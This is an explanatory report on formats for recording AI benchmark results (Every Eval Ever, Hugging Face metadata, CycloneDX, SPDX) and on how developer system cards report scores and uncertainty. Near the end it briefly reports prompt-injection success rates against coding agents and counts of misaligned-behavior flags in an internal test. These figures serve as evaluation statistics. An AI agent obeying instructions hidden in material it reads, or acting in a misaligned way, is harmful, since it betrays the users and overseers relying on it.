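Inspect, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM store much of the same information under different names, and many published scores come with no log. Every Eval Ever is a schema for recording results from any of these sources in one format, and a public collection of such records. The project doesn't run tests itself. The idea came out of a 2024 workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits, launched the project in February 2026, and Batzner and colleagues published a paper about it in June.

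### Why the schema accepts incomplete records

Most published results omit some of the settings used to produce them, and replacing them with better-documented ones would be expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the roughly 230,000 results in the collection would cost about $4,000 with a very cheap model and $370,000 with an expensive one plus a judge model. They assume short questions and answers and leave out agents and reasoning models, so the real cost would be much higher.

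Every Eval Ever keeps its list of required fields short. Contributors who don't know a setting should leave it out or mark it as unknown rather than fill in a default. About 150 researchers gave feedback on the design. A field got into the schema if at least one existing harness or publication already reported it, and if most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score and expected others to be able to supply it. Anything else can go into `additional_details`, a free-form space that appears in several parts of a record.

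### What a record contains

Each record covers one evaluation run of one model and can hold several scores. The table lists the required fields of version 0.2.0, plus `eval_library`, which version 0.2.2 also requires. In July 2026, EvalEval's *Review summary* of comments on the schema discussed version 0.2.2.

| Block | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | `schema_version`, `evaluation_id`, `retrieved_timestamp` | `evaluation_timestamp` |
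| `source_metadata` | Type of source, organization that provides the data, `evaluator_relationship` | Name and address of the source |
| `eval_library` | Harness name and version | Other details |
| `model_info` | Name and identifier | Developer, hosting platform or local software |
| `evaluation_results` | Evaluation name, dataset, whether lower is better, score | Uncertainty, judge model, time of each result |
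| `generation_config` | None | Temperature, token limit, prompt, tools, time limits |
| `detailed_evaluation_results` | None | Location, checksum and length of the item-level file |

The source type is "documentation" if the contributor copied the score from a paper or leaderboard, and "evaluation_run" if the score comes directly from a run. The only required date is the record's creation date, so a score from 2023 can carry only a 2026 date. A score on a continuous scale must come with the scale's minimum and maximum, which lets a program detect that LLaMA's 63.4 and Hugging Face's 0.637 are on different scales. For datasets on Hugging Face, a record can also list the items the evaluator used. OpenAI could have used this to show which 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems it ran.

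Item-level data goes in a separate file with one line per item. A line can hold a single question and answer, a longer conversation, or an agent's full sequence of messages and tool calls. The main record can store a checksum of this file, so a reader can tell whether the file has changed. Batzner and colleagues used such files to fit the same kind of model as NIST's simplest GLMM, which subtracts item difficulty from ability, to three benchmarks. They found that the items in Wordle Arena, a word-puzzle benchmark, were generally harder and more varied in difficulty than those in GPQA-Diamond.

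For the model that scored 80% on 500 items, an invented record with little beyond the required fields could look like this:

```json
{"schema_version": "0.2.2",
 "evaluation_id": "example-500/example/model-2026-10/1793000000",
 "retrieved_timestamp": "1793000000",
 "source_metadata": {
   "source_type": "documentation",
   "source_organization_name": "Example Lab",
   "evaluator_relationship": "first_party"},
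 "eval_library": {"name": "unknown", "version": "unknown"},
 "model_info": {"name": "Example Model", "id": "example/model-2026-10"},
 "evaluation_results": [{
   "evaluation_name": "Example-500",
   "source_data": {"dataset_name": "Example-500", "source_type": "other"},
   "metric_config": {"lower_is_better": false, "score_type": "continuous",
     "min_score": 0, "max_score": 1},
   "score_details": {"score": 0.80}}]}
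```

The record identifies the model and shows that the score came from its developer. It has no prompt, temperature, item count or error bar. Even the required harness field contains only "unknown", the fallback that EvalEval's reviewers suggest documenting. A program could not determine from this record whether the score was comparable with any other.

### Who ran the evaluation

The paper and the schema list different values for `evaluator_relationship`, the field that separates first-party from third-party results. Batzner and colleagues list "first_party", "third_party" and "self", which is for results that the record's contributors produced themselves. Version 0.2.0 of the schema allows "first_party", "third_party", "collaborative" and "other", so a record labeled "self" would fail validation.

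"Self" also records a different kind of information from the other values. It shows that contributors ran their own evaluation, but not whether they are the model's developer or outsiders, which readers need to know.

Aggregators such as LLM Stats, which collects scores that other organizations produced, cause a similar problem. If the field described the aggregator's relationship to the model, a developer's own score would be labeled third-party once LLM Stats copied it. In July, EvalEval listed a proposal to base the label on whoever produced the score and still name LLM Stats as the aggregator. Both the proposal and the complaint behind it were open at the time. Until contributors use the field consistently, a count of independent results in the collection could be too high.

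### The uncertainty block

The schema has a better place for error bars than most leaderboards do. For the clustered version of the running example, the block could be:

```json
{"uncertainty": {
  "standard_error": {"value": 0.031, "method": "analytic, clustered by passage"},
  "confidence_interval": {"lower": 0.739, "upper": 0.861,
    "confidence_level": 0.95, "method": "normal"},
  "standard_deviation": 0.40,
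  "num_samples": 500}}
```

Another field, `num_bootstrap_samples`, gives the number of resamples if the evaluator used a bootstrap. The standard deviation, 0.40, describes the spread of the item scores. Dividing it by the square root of 500 gives the ordinary standard error, 0.018, so a program can detect that the reported 0.031 must include some correction, which is identified in the method field.

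The whole uncertainty block is optional in version 0.2.0 and remains so in 0.2.2. An evaluator who includes a standard error must give its value but can omit the method. An interval must include both endpoints but can omit the confidence level, so a reader may not know whether it is a 90% or a 99% interval.

The block also has no field for the quantity being estimated. Inspect's usual standard error describes generalized accuracy, while the published Terminal-Bench 2.0 errors describe only the variation between repeated runs. The project's converters for these sources put both numbers in `standard_error`. A program that compared them would make the mistake NIST warns about, because the required fields don't show that the two numbers measure different things. The number of clusters, the number of answers per item and any excluded sources of variation also have no fields of their own.

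Version 0.2.0 has no contamination field, and the 0.2.2 fields that Batzner and colleagues describe don't include one either. A contributor can put a contamination note in `additional_details`, but different contributors would probably name it differently, so a program could not search for it reliably.

### Converting logs and checking records

The project provides converters for HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect, because few evaluators would reformat their logs by hand. Volunteers have added converters for leaderboards, including ARC Prize and SWE-bench Verified.

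A converter has to reconcile differences in meaning as well as names. lm-evaluation-harness records whether a higher score is better, and the converter reverses this value to fill in `lower_is_better`. The Inspect converter can replace a vague model name, such as "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini", with a dated one from the model's responses, such as "openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18".

Conversion can also introduce errors. If an item in an lm-evaluation-harness log has no numeric score, the converter enters a score of 0 and marks the answer as wrong. The schema's designers wanted to avoid silent defaults like this, because they make a failure of the scoring code look like a failure of the model. The HELM converter copies HELM's standard deviation, which describes variation between trials, into a field of the uncertainty block that the schema defines as the spread of item scores. Anyone who divides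 that number by the square root of the number of items will get the wrong standard error.

Validation catches neither problem. Contributors can validate a file on their own computers, and EvalEvalBot can check submissions to the collection. Both checks cover required fields, correct types and permitted values. The bot also checks that any files the record mentions exist, and warns about likely duplicates without rejecting them.

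### How the project handles conflicts and corrections

Each record gets a random identifier, and nobody may change a record's contents after the project accepts it, because changes could prevent researchers from reproducing earlier analyses. Both of the conflicting MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B stay in the collection, and the maintainers don't decide which is right.

Batzner and colleagues propose two ways to deal with errors. For a correction, the contributor submits a new record, and the old one gets a `superseded_by` field pointing to it. For a retraction, the old record stays, with a flag and a short reason. They also describe a hypothetical dispute in which an agent's developers complain that a leaderboard used an outdated harness. The maintainers would mark the record as disputed and invite the developers to submit a new result from the current version.

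These rules were still a proposal when the paper came out, because no dispute had yet arisen. They preserve history, but anyone who uses the data must check for flags and duplicates. Otherwise they will average retracted scores with valid ones and may count the same result twice. The recommended `evaluation_id` makes duplicates harder to find because it includes the record's creation time. As one reviewer pointed out, submitting the same result again produces a different identifier.

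### What the collection contains

By May 2026 the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 formats. Those totals count names, and some models have more than one. In the paper's list of the most frequently evaluated models, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" has 610 results and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" has 604. The list also includes "Human", which is not a model. The entry listed as the most common benchmark is a data feed from the company Artificial Analysis that combines scores on many tests with prices and speeds.

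About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, and another 12% from Hugging Face. Batzner and colleagues measured how often certain fields had a value:

| Field | Filled in, average over 31 formats |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source or dataset | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Sample count in the uncertainty block | 30% |
| Inference platform (the host) | 27% |
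| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum tokens | 23% |
| Number of model parameters | 3% |
| Model license | 3% |

These averages give every format equal weight, however many results it contains. If one format has 900 results without a temperature and another has 100 results with one, the fill rate is 50% when averaged over formats but 10% when averaged over results. In the real data, the inference platform has a 27% fill rate when averaged over formats, but about 81% of results omit it and another 18% list it as "unknown", so only about 1% name a platform.

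IBM Research writes that model providers named the platform 2% of the time and gave settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time. The first figure is an average over results and the second is an average over formats, so they aren't comparable. Most of the results came from papers and leaderboards, not directly from providers. A field may be blank even if the original source gave the setting, because a paper may mention the temperature in a paragraph that the software extracting its scores didn't capture.

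The 30% fill rate for sample count is weak evidence of how many results have error bars. A reader can calculate the ordinary standard error from a record with a score of 0.80 and a sample count of 500 if each item scores 0 or 1 and the items are independent. The published fill rates don't show how often evaluators supplied a standard error or interval themselves.

### One model with two perplexities

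Batzner and colleagues used the format to examine why papers report different perplexities for the same model on the same text. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower values are better. Researchers often use it to check whether compression has damaged a model.

To calculate perplexity, an evaluator adds up the model's prediction losses over the whole text. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If L is the total loss and N is the number of units in the text, then

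perplexity = e^(L / N)

The script released with GPTQ, a compression method, counts tokens. lm-evaluation-harness reports perplexity per word or per byte instead. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the results were:

| Model | Per token | Per word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

According to Batzner and colleagues, L is the same in both columns and only N changes. A text has at least as many tokens as words here, so dividing by words gives a larger number. The figures imply about 1.05 tokens per word for OPT and 1.28 for Llama. Each model splits text in its own way, so no single conversion factor would work for both.

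If a researcher compresses OPT-6.7B without changing its predictions, then compares its measured perplexity of 12.29 per word with a published 10.86 per token, the compression will wrongly appear to have made the model worse. The lm-evaluation-harness converter prevents this mistake by keeping metric names such as `word_perplexity`. Records entered by hand are safe from it only if the contributor writes down the unit, as the team did for the GPTQ results.

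### Rerunning fourteen HELM benchmarks

A second study tested whether old results could be reproduced item by item. The team reran three open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen benchmarks and compared the results with HELM's published records. None of the benchmarks involved conversations or agents.

After converting both sets of results, the team matched items by a hash of the prompt and the first correct answer. It then calculated how often the old and new runs gave an item the same score on the same metric. This comparison worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The three failures were all on Entity-Matching, a test on pairs of product listings.

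The two Entity-Matching runs each had 1,000 items, numbered identically, but had no items in common. HELM builds a table of product pairs and draws a random sample from it with a fixed seed, which should select the same rows every time. A newer version of pandas, a widely used data library, had changed the order of the rows, so the same seed picked different pairs. The team confirmed this by recreating the older software environment, which reproduced the original items.

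Matching the results by item number would have produced a normal-looking but meaningless score comparison. The same could happen with the tables of item scores that evaluators need for paired comparisons. Adding a hash of each item's contents would guard against this without normally revealing the questions, although someone could guess a very short or predictable item.

On the reasoning benchmark SyntheticReasoning-Natural, Pythia's published answers were empty and scored zero, while those from the new run contained text and sometimes earned points. HELM set the model to stop at the first line break, but every answer in the original run began with one, so HELM cut them all to nothing before scoring. The original run had apparently used the hosting company Together AI, and the new one used Hugging Face's software on local hardware. The converted records showed the empty answers, but the team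 had to check HELM's own files and code to learn about the host.

**Random sampling.** On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the runs agreed on about 92% of scores for all three models. The temperature was 1.0, so some disagreement was inevitable. If a model has probability p of getting an item right in each run, two runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Two independent runs on an item with a 4% chance of success will agree about 92% of the time, mostly because both fail. Two runs on a hard benchmark can therefore agree on most items and still have no correct items in common. The match isn't exact, since the published files kept one answer per item and the new files kept five.

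Smaller differences remained, mainly for Pythia, and the team could not separate possible causes such as numerical precision and serving software. IBM Research says the results "aligned nicely" overall. That is a fair description of the scores, but two runs can get the same score with different answers. The comparison also used small models from 2023 and simple tests. Agent runs would probably be much harder to reproduce.

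### What optional fields cost

The HELM study depended on item-level files and recorded settings, which a minimal record lacks. If the team had started from scores like the 80% in the invented record, it could have found a gap between them but not explained it. The design therefore works well for preserving old results but less well for deciding which of them to compare.

OpenEval made the opposite choice and built every entry around a test item. Its archive had responses from 444 models, compared with more than 22,000 model names in Every Eval Ever. Some of the difference comes from duplicate names, but requiring item-level data would exclude most results copied from papers.

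Users can get some of the benefits of stricter rules by filtering the collection. Someone comparing two models might accept only records with a known harness version, prompt and item count. Such a filter has to treat "unknown" as missing. Requiring a named host would remove about 99% of the results. EvalEval could make filtering easier by publishing standard levels of completeness, which would show when a record is complete enough to archive but not to use as evidence for a comparison.

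The July review found other problems in the schema itself, with all 79 comments unresolved. Reviewers disagreed about what `evaluation_id` should identify, and `metric_id` drew more comments than any other field. One reviewer complained that the schema has no flag for averages over a whole suite of tests. For example, Global MMLU Lite has a score for each language and another for all languages together, and both look like ordinary results, so a program that averages every entry would count each language twice.

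The schema is also designed for one model per record, so it can't properly describe a run like the one in which Claude Opus 4.8 took over tasks from Claude Fable 5. The maintainers plan to support several models later. The project's instructions were out of date, and reviewers wanted clearer rules on naming evaluations and on when to write "unknown", especially in fields that hold numbers.

### Who uses it, and why developers might not

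Some groups have begun to adopt the format. An AI project within Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, chose version 0.2.2 for sharing results between its testing tools, according to *Cross-project result envelope tracking*. The developers had planned to add their own top-level field, but the schema forbids unknown fields there, so they moved their data to `additional_details`. In May 2026 they had a working demonstration but still had to build the converters for individual tools. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, September 2026) presents joint work with the institute behind Inspect. The collection also supplies data for the Evaluation Cards audit, and a tool described in EvalEval's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* copies some scores to Hugging Face model pages.

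There is less evidence that leading AI developers submit their own results. The paper's list of source organizations includes 108 results from Google DeepMind and none from OpenAI or Anthropic. The list shows where data came from but not who uploaded it, so someone else may have submitted the DeepMind results.

Developers have little to gain from submitting results. Batzner and colleagues themselves call evaluation infrastructure a public good that everyone needs but nobody has enough incentive to build alone. Recording the harness, prompt and number of attempts makes it easier for rivals to challenge a developer's score. Developers still get publicity if they publish only a score, such as 80%, and outsiders may add it to the collection anyway.

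Contributors to the project can earn co-authorship of its papers, and organizations that submit through their own Hugging Face accounts get a badge, according to EvalEval's *Get a verified checkmark*. The badge confirms only who sent the data, but readers could easily mistake it for a sign that someone independently reran the test.

Jan Batzner, one of the project's leaders, told IBM Research that reporting practices shift once a community sets a new standard, and that more metadata could especially help small model providers. That benefit is plausible for little-known developers whose scores people wouldn't otherwise trust. The hope for large developers is that visible gaps will embarrass them, but this is unlikely while nearly every record has the same gaps. Converters make results easy to submit, and independent evaluators can contribute without a developer's permission. But those evaluators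 can't supply settings that only the developer knows, so those fields will probably stay blank until customers or regulators insist on them.

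## Scores stored with the model: Hugging Face metadata and CycloneDX

Every Eval Ever keeps results in a separate collection. Other formats store a score beside the model's weights, or in an inventory of the software that contains the model, so that people who download or install the model can find it. These formats grew out of the model card, which *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed as a one- or two-page description of a model.

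Under the proposal, presented at a conference in January 2019, developers would break down each test's results by group (such as age, sex or skin type), by combinations of groups, and by conditions such as lighting, instead of reporting only one score. They would also give confidence intervals where possible and explain the calculation, for instance as an average of five runs. A sample card for a smile detector gave four error rates for each age and gender group, with 95% intervals. It showed that an unusually large share of the older men labeled as smiling were not smiling, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

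The sample card presented these results as charts, which a program can't easily read. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that anyone could soon standardize model cards enough to prevent misleading ones. Later structured formats kept the metric and its value, but most have no field for an interval or a subgroup.

### The older Hugging Face block

A model card on Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, is a README file with a block of metadata at the top. The block is written in YAML, a plain-text format that shows structure by indentation. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes a part of this metadata called `model-index`, which the company based on a format from Papers with Code, a site that tracked research results.

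The documentation's example is a score of 64.59 for the model Yi-34B on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a science test. The metric's name is "AI2 Reasoning Challenge (25-Shot)", where "25-Shot" means that the prompt contained 25 solved examples. A program would have to extract the number of examples from the name, and another contributor might write the name differently.

lewtun's *Test*, a change that a Hugging Face employee proposed to one model's card, has an accuracy of 0.8967889908256881 on SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative. The validation set has 872 sentences, so the model got 782 right. The usual 95% interval for generalized accuracy is about 87.7% to 91.7%. The entry has sixteen decimal places, but the format offers no field for an error of about two points either way.

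### Community Evals

In February 2026 Hugging Face introduced a second format, and it now labels `model-index` "legacy" in its software library. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), the launch post, says that papers, model cards and evaluation platforms report different scores for the same model. In the new format, each score is in a small file in the `.eval_results` folder of the model's repository. An `eval.yaml` file in the benchmark's repository defines the test, and Hugging Face gathers the scores into a leaderboard on the benchmark's page.

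The table combines the fields of the older format, taken from ND-CRANE's guide *Hugging Face Model Cards*, with those of the new format, taken from Hugging Face's documentation, *Evaluation Results*.

| Information | `model-index` | `.eval_results` |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | `dataset.type` and `dataset.name`, required | `dataset.id`, required |
| Task | `task.type`, required | `dataset.task_id`, required |
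| Version of the benchmark | `dataset.revision` | `dataset.revision` |
| Metric | `metrics.type`, required | No field |
| Score | `metrics.value`, required | `value`, required |
| Date | No field | `date` |
| Source | `source` | `source.url`, `source.name`, `source.user` |
| Verification | `verified` | `verifyToken` |
| Test settings | Arguments for loading the data and computing the metric | `notes`, as free text |
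| Error or interval | No field | No field |

For the model that scored 80% on 500 items, an entry with invented details could be:

```yaml
- dataset:
    id: example-org/example-500
    task_id: default
    revision: 7c1e0b4
  value: 80.0
  date: "2026-10-20"
  source:
    url: <address of the full result record>
    name: Full record
  notes: "5-shot, no tools; 95% CI 73.9 to 86.1, clustered by passage"
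```

A person can read the interval in the notes, but a program that ranks models will read only the 80.0. It may also misinterpret that number, because the new format has no field for units. Hugging Face's own documentation gives one score as a percentage (20.90 for Humanity's Last Exam) and another as a proportion (0.412 for GPQA).

The date is optional and defaults to when someone added the file, so an old score can look new. The same can happen in Every Eval Ever.

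### Settings that belong to the benchmark

The short entries make more sense if the benchmark fixes the test settings. The `eval.yaml` file for Humanity's Last Exam contains the instructions for the model and specifies OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, so anyone who follows it doesn't need to repeat those details with each score. Because the file is in the benchmark's repository, the `revision` field can identify the exact version of both the questions and the instructions.

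However, an `eval.yaml` file can contain very little. The documentation's minimal example, for a mathematics competition, has only a name, a description, a task identifier and the name of the evaluation software. The launch post says results must match the benchmark's definition, but it also invites people to submit scores from papers and model cards, even though those scores may come from different prompts. An ordinary entry has no field to show whether the evaluator followed the file.

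A benchmark can define several tasks, each with its own leaderboard, so ARC Prize could put standard and adapted scores under separate tasks. If both kinds shared a task, only the free-text notes could distinguish them.

### Who can add or remove a score

Anyone with an account can propose a score for any model through a pull request, a suggested change that the repository's owner can accept or reject. The score appears on the model's page immediately, with a "community" badge that stays only while the request is open. Once the owner accepts an outsider's score, readers have to check the source or the file's history to learn that the result didn't come from the developer.

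The owner can also close the request, which removes the score from the page. This lets developers remove accurate results they dislike, though Hugging Face presents it as a way to handle disputes. Every Eval Ever, by contrast, keeps conflicting scores side by side. Benchmark maintainers can also hide a model from their leaderboard and hide its results on that benchmark from the model's page. OpenAI owns the GSM8K repository, so it could in principle hide a rival's GSM8K scores.

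### What "verified" means

In the older format, `verified: true` meant that the score came from Hugging Face's own evaluation service. In the newer format, the "verified" badge requires a valid token showing that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's computing service with Inspect. EvalEval also labels its checkmark "verified", but that checkmark confirms only who sent the data, so a program shouldn't treat the three marks as equivalent.

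A token is good evidence that someone didn't just type in a number, and it makes a rerun easier. The launch post goes further and claims that verified badges prove that results can be reproduced. But one run isn't a replication, and the evaluator may have discarded other runs, as with any Inspect log. The badge also doesn't address contamination, and Hugging Face acknowledges that the system won't stop developers from training on test sets.

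### CycloneDX: a model as a software component

Companies use a bill of materials to list the components of their software, so they can quickly find every product that contains, say, a library with a security flaw. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a format for these lists called CycloneDX, which has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5. Ecma International adopted the current version, 1.7, as *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) in December 2025. Version 2.0 is in development.

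A model is a component of type `machine-learning-model` and can have a `modelCard` object. Results go under `quantitativeAnalysis`, in a list called `performanceMetrics`. Each entry has up to four fields:

- `type`, the name of the metric;
- `value`, the score;
- `slice`, the part of the data that the score covers;
- `confidenceInterval`, which contains `lowerBound` and `upperBound`.

CycloneDX took this structure from Google's TensorFlow Model Card Toolkit, which has the same four fields. Its `slice` field is the closest match in any of these formats to the subgroups in the 2019 proposal. A developer could give the smile detector's error rate for older men in one entry and for younger women in another, each with its own interval.

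For the running example, an entry might be:

```json
{"type": "Example-500 accuracy",
 "value": "0.80",
 "confidenceInterval": {"lowerBound": "0.739", "upperBound": "0.861"}}
```

All four fields are optional, according to the code documentation for version 1.6, *Class ModelCard_QuantitativeAnalysis_PerformanceMetrics*. An entry has no field for the confidence level, the method or the number of items, so readers can't tell that this is a 95% interval that accounts for clusters. The benchmark's name and any settings have to go into `type`.

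OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, has an error in its example of a confidence interval. It lists Qwen-7B with an MMLU score of 58.2 and an interval from 94.28 to 95.72, which doesn't contain the score. The guide describes the interval as "95% ±0.72", so the bounds apparently come from applying the margin to the confidence level instead of the score. With MMLU's 14,042 test questions, the usual interval would be about 57.4 to 59.0.

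Validation would probably miss this mistake. SBoM, a software library for CycloneDX files, defines both bounds in version 1.7 as optional text, so a basic check of fields and types would accept 94.28. An evaluator would need a separate program to convert the text to numbers and check that the score lies between the bounds.

### SPDX: a name and a value

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, is another widely used format for software inventories. Version 3 added an AI profile, a set of fields for describing models. The project published a release candidate of version 3.1 in January 2026, but SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) listed no final release by mid-October, so 3.0.1 is still the version to use.

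The profile describes a model as an `AIPackage` and stores the results in a field called `metric`. According to SPDX's *metric*, this field covers accuracy, uncertainty, fairness, robustness and more, but each entry is a key and a value. In an example from SPDX AI, the key is "f1", a measure that combines two kinds of classification error, and the value is "0.4669192". The entry doesn't identify the test data.

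A developer could add an interval by inventing keys such as "f1_lower" and "f1_upper", but other programs wouldn't look for them. The draft of version 3.1 keeps the same structure. A second field, `metricDecisionThreshold`, gives the cut-off used to compute a metric, such as the probability above which a classifier outputs yes. This is useful for a spam filter but has little relevance to most language-model benchmarks.

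ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists the supplier, download location, version, purpose and release date as mandatory, and `metric` as optional. The mandatory fields show that the format is for helping a company work out which model it has installed. They don't show how well that model performs.

### How often the fields are likely to be filled

Neither Hugging Face format has a field for an interval, so developers who publish one there put it in the notes or the card's text. CycloneDX has fields for an interval, but a developer who copies a score from a model card without one will leave them blank. Whether an inventory includes scores at all depends partly on the software that creates it. Pitloom, a tool described in SPDX's October news, builds inventories automatically from Python projects and model files. Files of model weights seldom contain benchmark results, so these inventories will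 probably have no scores unless someone adds them by hand.

### What a score gains from staying with the model

People who compare models on Hugging Face see the scores without searching a separate database, and the repository's history shows when someone added or changed a score. Programs can also collect the scores. Only models with a repository on the site can have their scores stored this way. Results for closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra appear mostly on leaderboards and in their developers' long reports.

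The inventories can also identify a model's exact weights. CycloneDX can name a model by its repository and commit hash, a code that identifies one saved state of the repository, and can store a hash of each file. If a company's copy of a file has the same hash as the one in the inventory, the two files are almost certainly identical. None of the names for "gpt-4" that Reuel and colleagues found in different sources allows this check.

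### Linking back to a fuller record

EvalEval's tool for copying Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face supports four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K. It copies the dataset, task, score and date, and adds a link to the original record. Readers can find the harness version, settings and any error bar there if the contributor included them, but a minimal Every Eval Ever record contains little more than the Hugging Face entry.

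Before proposing a score, the tool compares it with the scores already in the model's repository and in open pull requests. It flags any conflict and submits nothing until the user confirms.

A Hugging Face entry can identify the version of the benchmark but has no field for the version of the model. If a developer uploads new weights to the same repository, the old score stays on the page. Comparing dates in the file history may reveal that a score is older than the current weights, but this check can fail because an evaluator could have tested an older copy long before submitting the result. A link to the full record helps only if that record identifies the exact weights.

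**Quantized copies.** Quantization stores a model's numbers with less precision, which makes the model smaller and can make it less accurate. Hugging Face's metadata can link a quantized copy to the original through `base_model` and `base_model_relation: quantized`, but the original's scores don't necessarily apply to the copy. One repository can also hold several quantized versions. The CycloneDX guide's example, Qwen3-8B-GGUF, has separate files at about four, five, six and eight bits per number. A score in that repository's `.eval_results` folder has no field for which file the evaluator tested. CycloneDX can list each file as a separate model with its own scores and name the original under `pedigree`.

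The links that EvalEval's tool creates lead to the current version of its collection rather than a fixed commit, so they will break if the maintainers reorganize the folders. If a new Every Eval Ever record superseded an old one, the Hugging Face page would still show the old score and link to the old record, so only readers who follow the link would learn of the correction.

If each entry also had the commit hash of the tested model and the name of the tested file, a program could detect changed weights and mismatched copies. To catch corrections, it would have to check the linked record for a replacement every time it used the score.

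## What developers publish: system cards and the Evaluation Cards audit

Developers of closed models don't publish weights, so outsiders have no repository where they can attach a score or check a file's hash. The fullest account of how such a model performed is usually the developer's own system card, which can be very long. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company that summarized it for software teams.

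Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some of these results depend on internal test software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public interface doesn't offer. OpenAI's and Google's cards had similar limitations. Anthropic gave more information than either company about contamination and how its models compare with competitors' models, but it had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data.

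### What comes with a score

Anthropic released its newest models, Fable and Mythos, on November 9, 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The benchmark table on the product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, gives scores for each model's highest available reasoning effort unless it lists another level. Anthropic's generally available models ran with safeguards on unless marked otherwise. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, which shows that the safeguards had little effect on performance on that benchmark.

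A more important footnote concerns CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test on which Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber 61%. The two companies' scores come from different tasks, so a program that copies only the table will record a clear win that a person who reads the footnote would discount. The page gives no item counts, numbers of runs or intervals, and refers readers to the system card for the methods.

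Developers describe different tests in different ways. The table shows two capability tests and three safety tests.

| Test | Model | Result | Details given with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | Extra-high effort, safeguards on |
| SRE-Bench (analyzing programs without their source code) | GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% on the first attempt | 99.2% within four attempts |
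| Prompt injection while coding | Claude Fable 5 | 0.41% of attacks succeeded | 200 attempts per scenario |
| Misaligned behavior on internal coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | About half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol | More than 54,000 tasks |
| Biology exercise with experts | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 13 of 16 participants said they needed the model | Number of participants, time limit, expert ratings |

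Publishing SRE-Bench scores for both one and four attempts is good practice, because together they show whether a model tends to fail on the same tasks each time. OpenAI also gives both for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had a 55.9% chance on every task and the attempts were independent, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts (1 − 0.441⁴). The actual figure is much lower because Sol mostly failed on the same tasks each time. In NIST's terms, most of the variation was between items, so repeating the test would add little precision to an estimate of generalized accuracy.

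In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Digital Applied reports that 0.41% of these attacks succeeded against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. If these are success rates per attempt, the same rate can mean very different levels of risk. At 0.41%, if attempts are independent and all scenarios are equally vulnerable, an attacker with 200 tries per scenario would break through in about 56% of scenarios (1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰). If all the successes came from one scenario in 50, the attacker would break through in only 2%. A result record should therefore give the success rate per attempt and per scenario, as well as the number of scenarios.

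**Misaligned behavior.** OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation on tasks from Codex, its coding agent. The number of tasks is large, but the precision of the comparison with Sol depends on how many flags each received. Without both counts, a ratio can't be converted into an uncertainty interval. For example, if Sol received 20 flags and Astra 10, the difference could be luck, but the same ratio with 2,000 and 1,000 flags almost certainly wouldn't be.

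Also to Anthropic's credit, its June card averages scores over five trials at maximum effort, according to Digital Applied. As in the running example, this makes the estimate of benchmark accuracy much more precise but helps less with generalized accuracy. Vellum's *Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos* praises the SWE-bench contamination analysis in Anthropic's April card as a rare kind of transparency.

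### A biology test and the STREAM standard

Some of the most important safety tests don't produce a benchmark score. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's account of an exercise in which experts used Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model.

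The Wilson intervals for these results are about 57% to 93% and 64% to 97%. These may be too narrow, because some participants worked in teams and teammates probably gave similar answers. Participants also had to imagine working without the model, which gives weaker evidence than a comparison with a group that worked without it.

The card also includes evidence that a percentage would leave out. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

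Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but says readers need to know what higher number would have changed the decision. Without a number set in advance, a developer can interpret each small increase as just short of the threshold. Setting one would let outsiders see when the developer had changed its mind, though the decision would still require judgment because one number can't summarize all this evidence.

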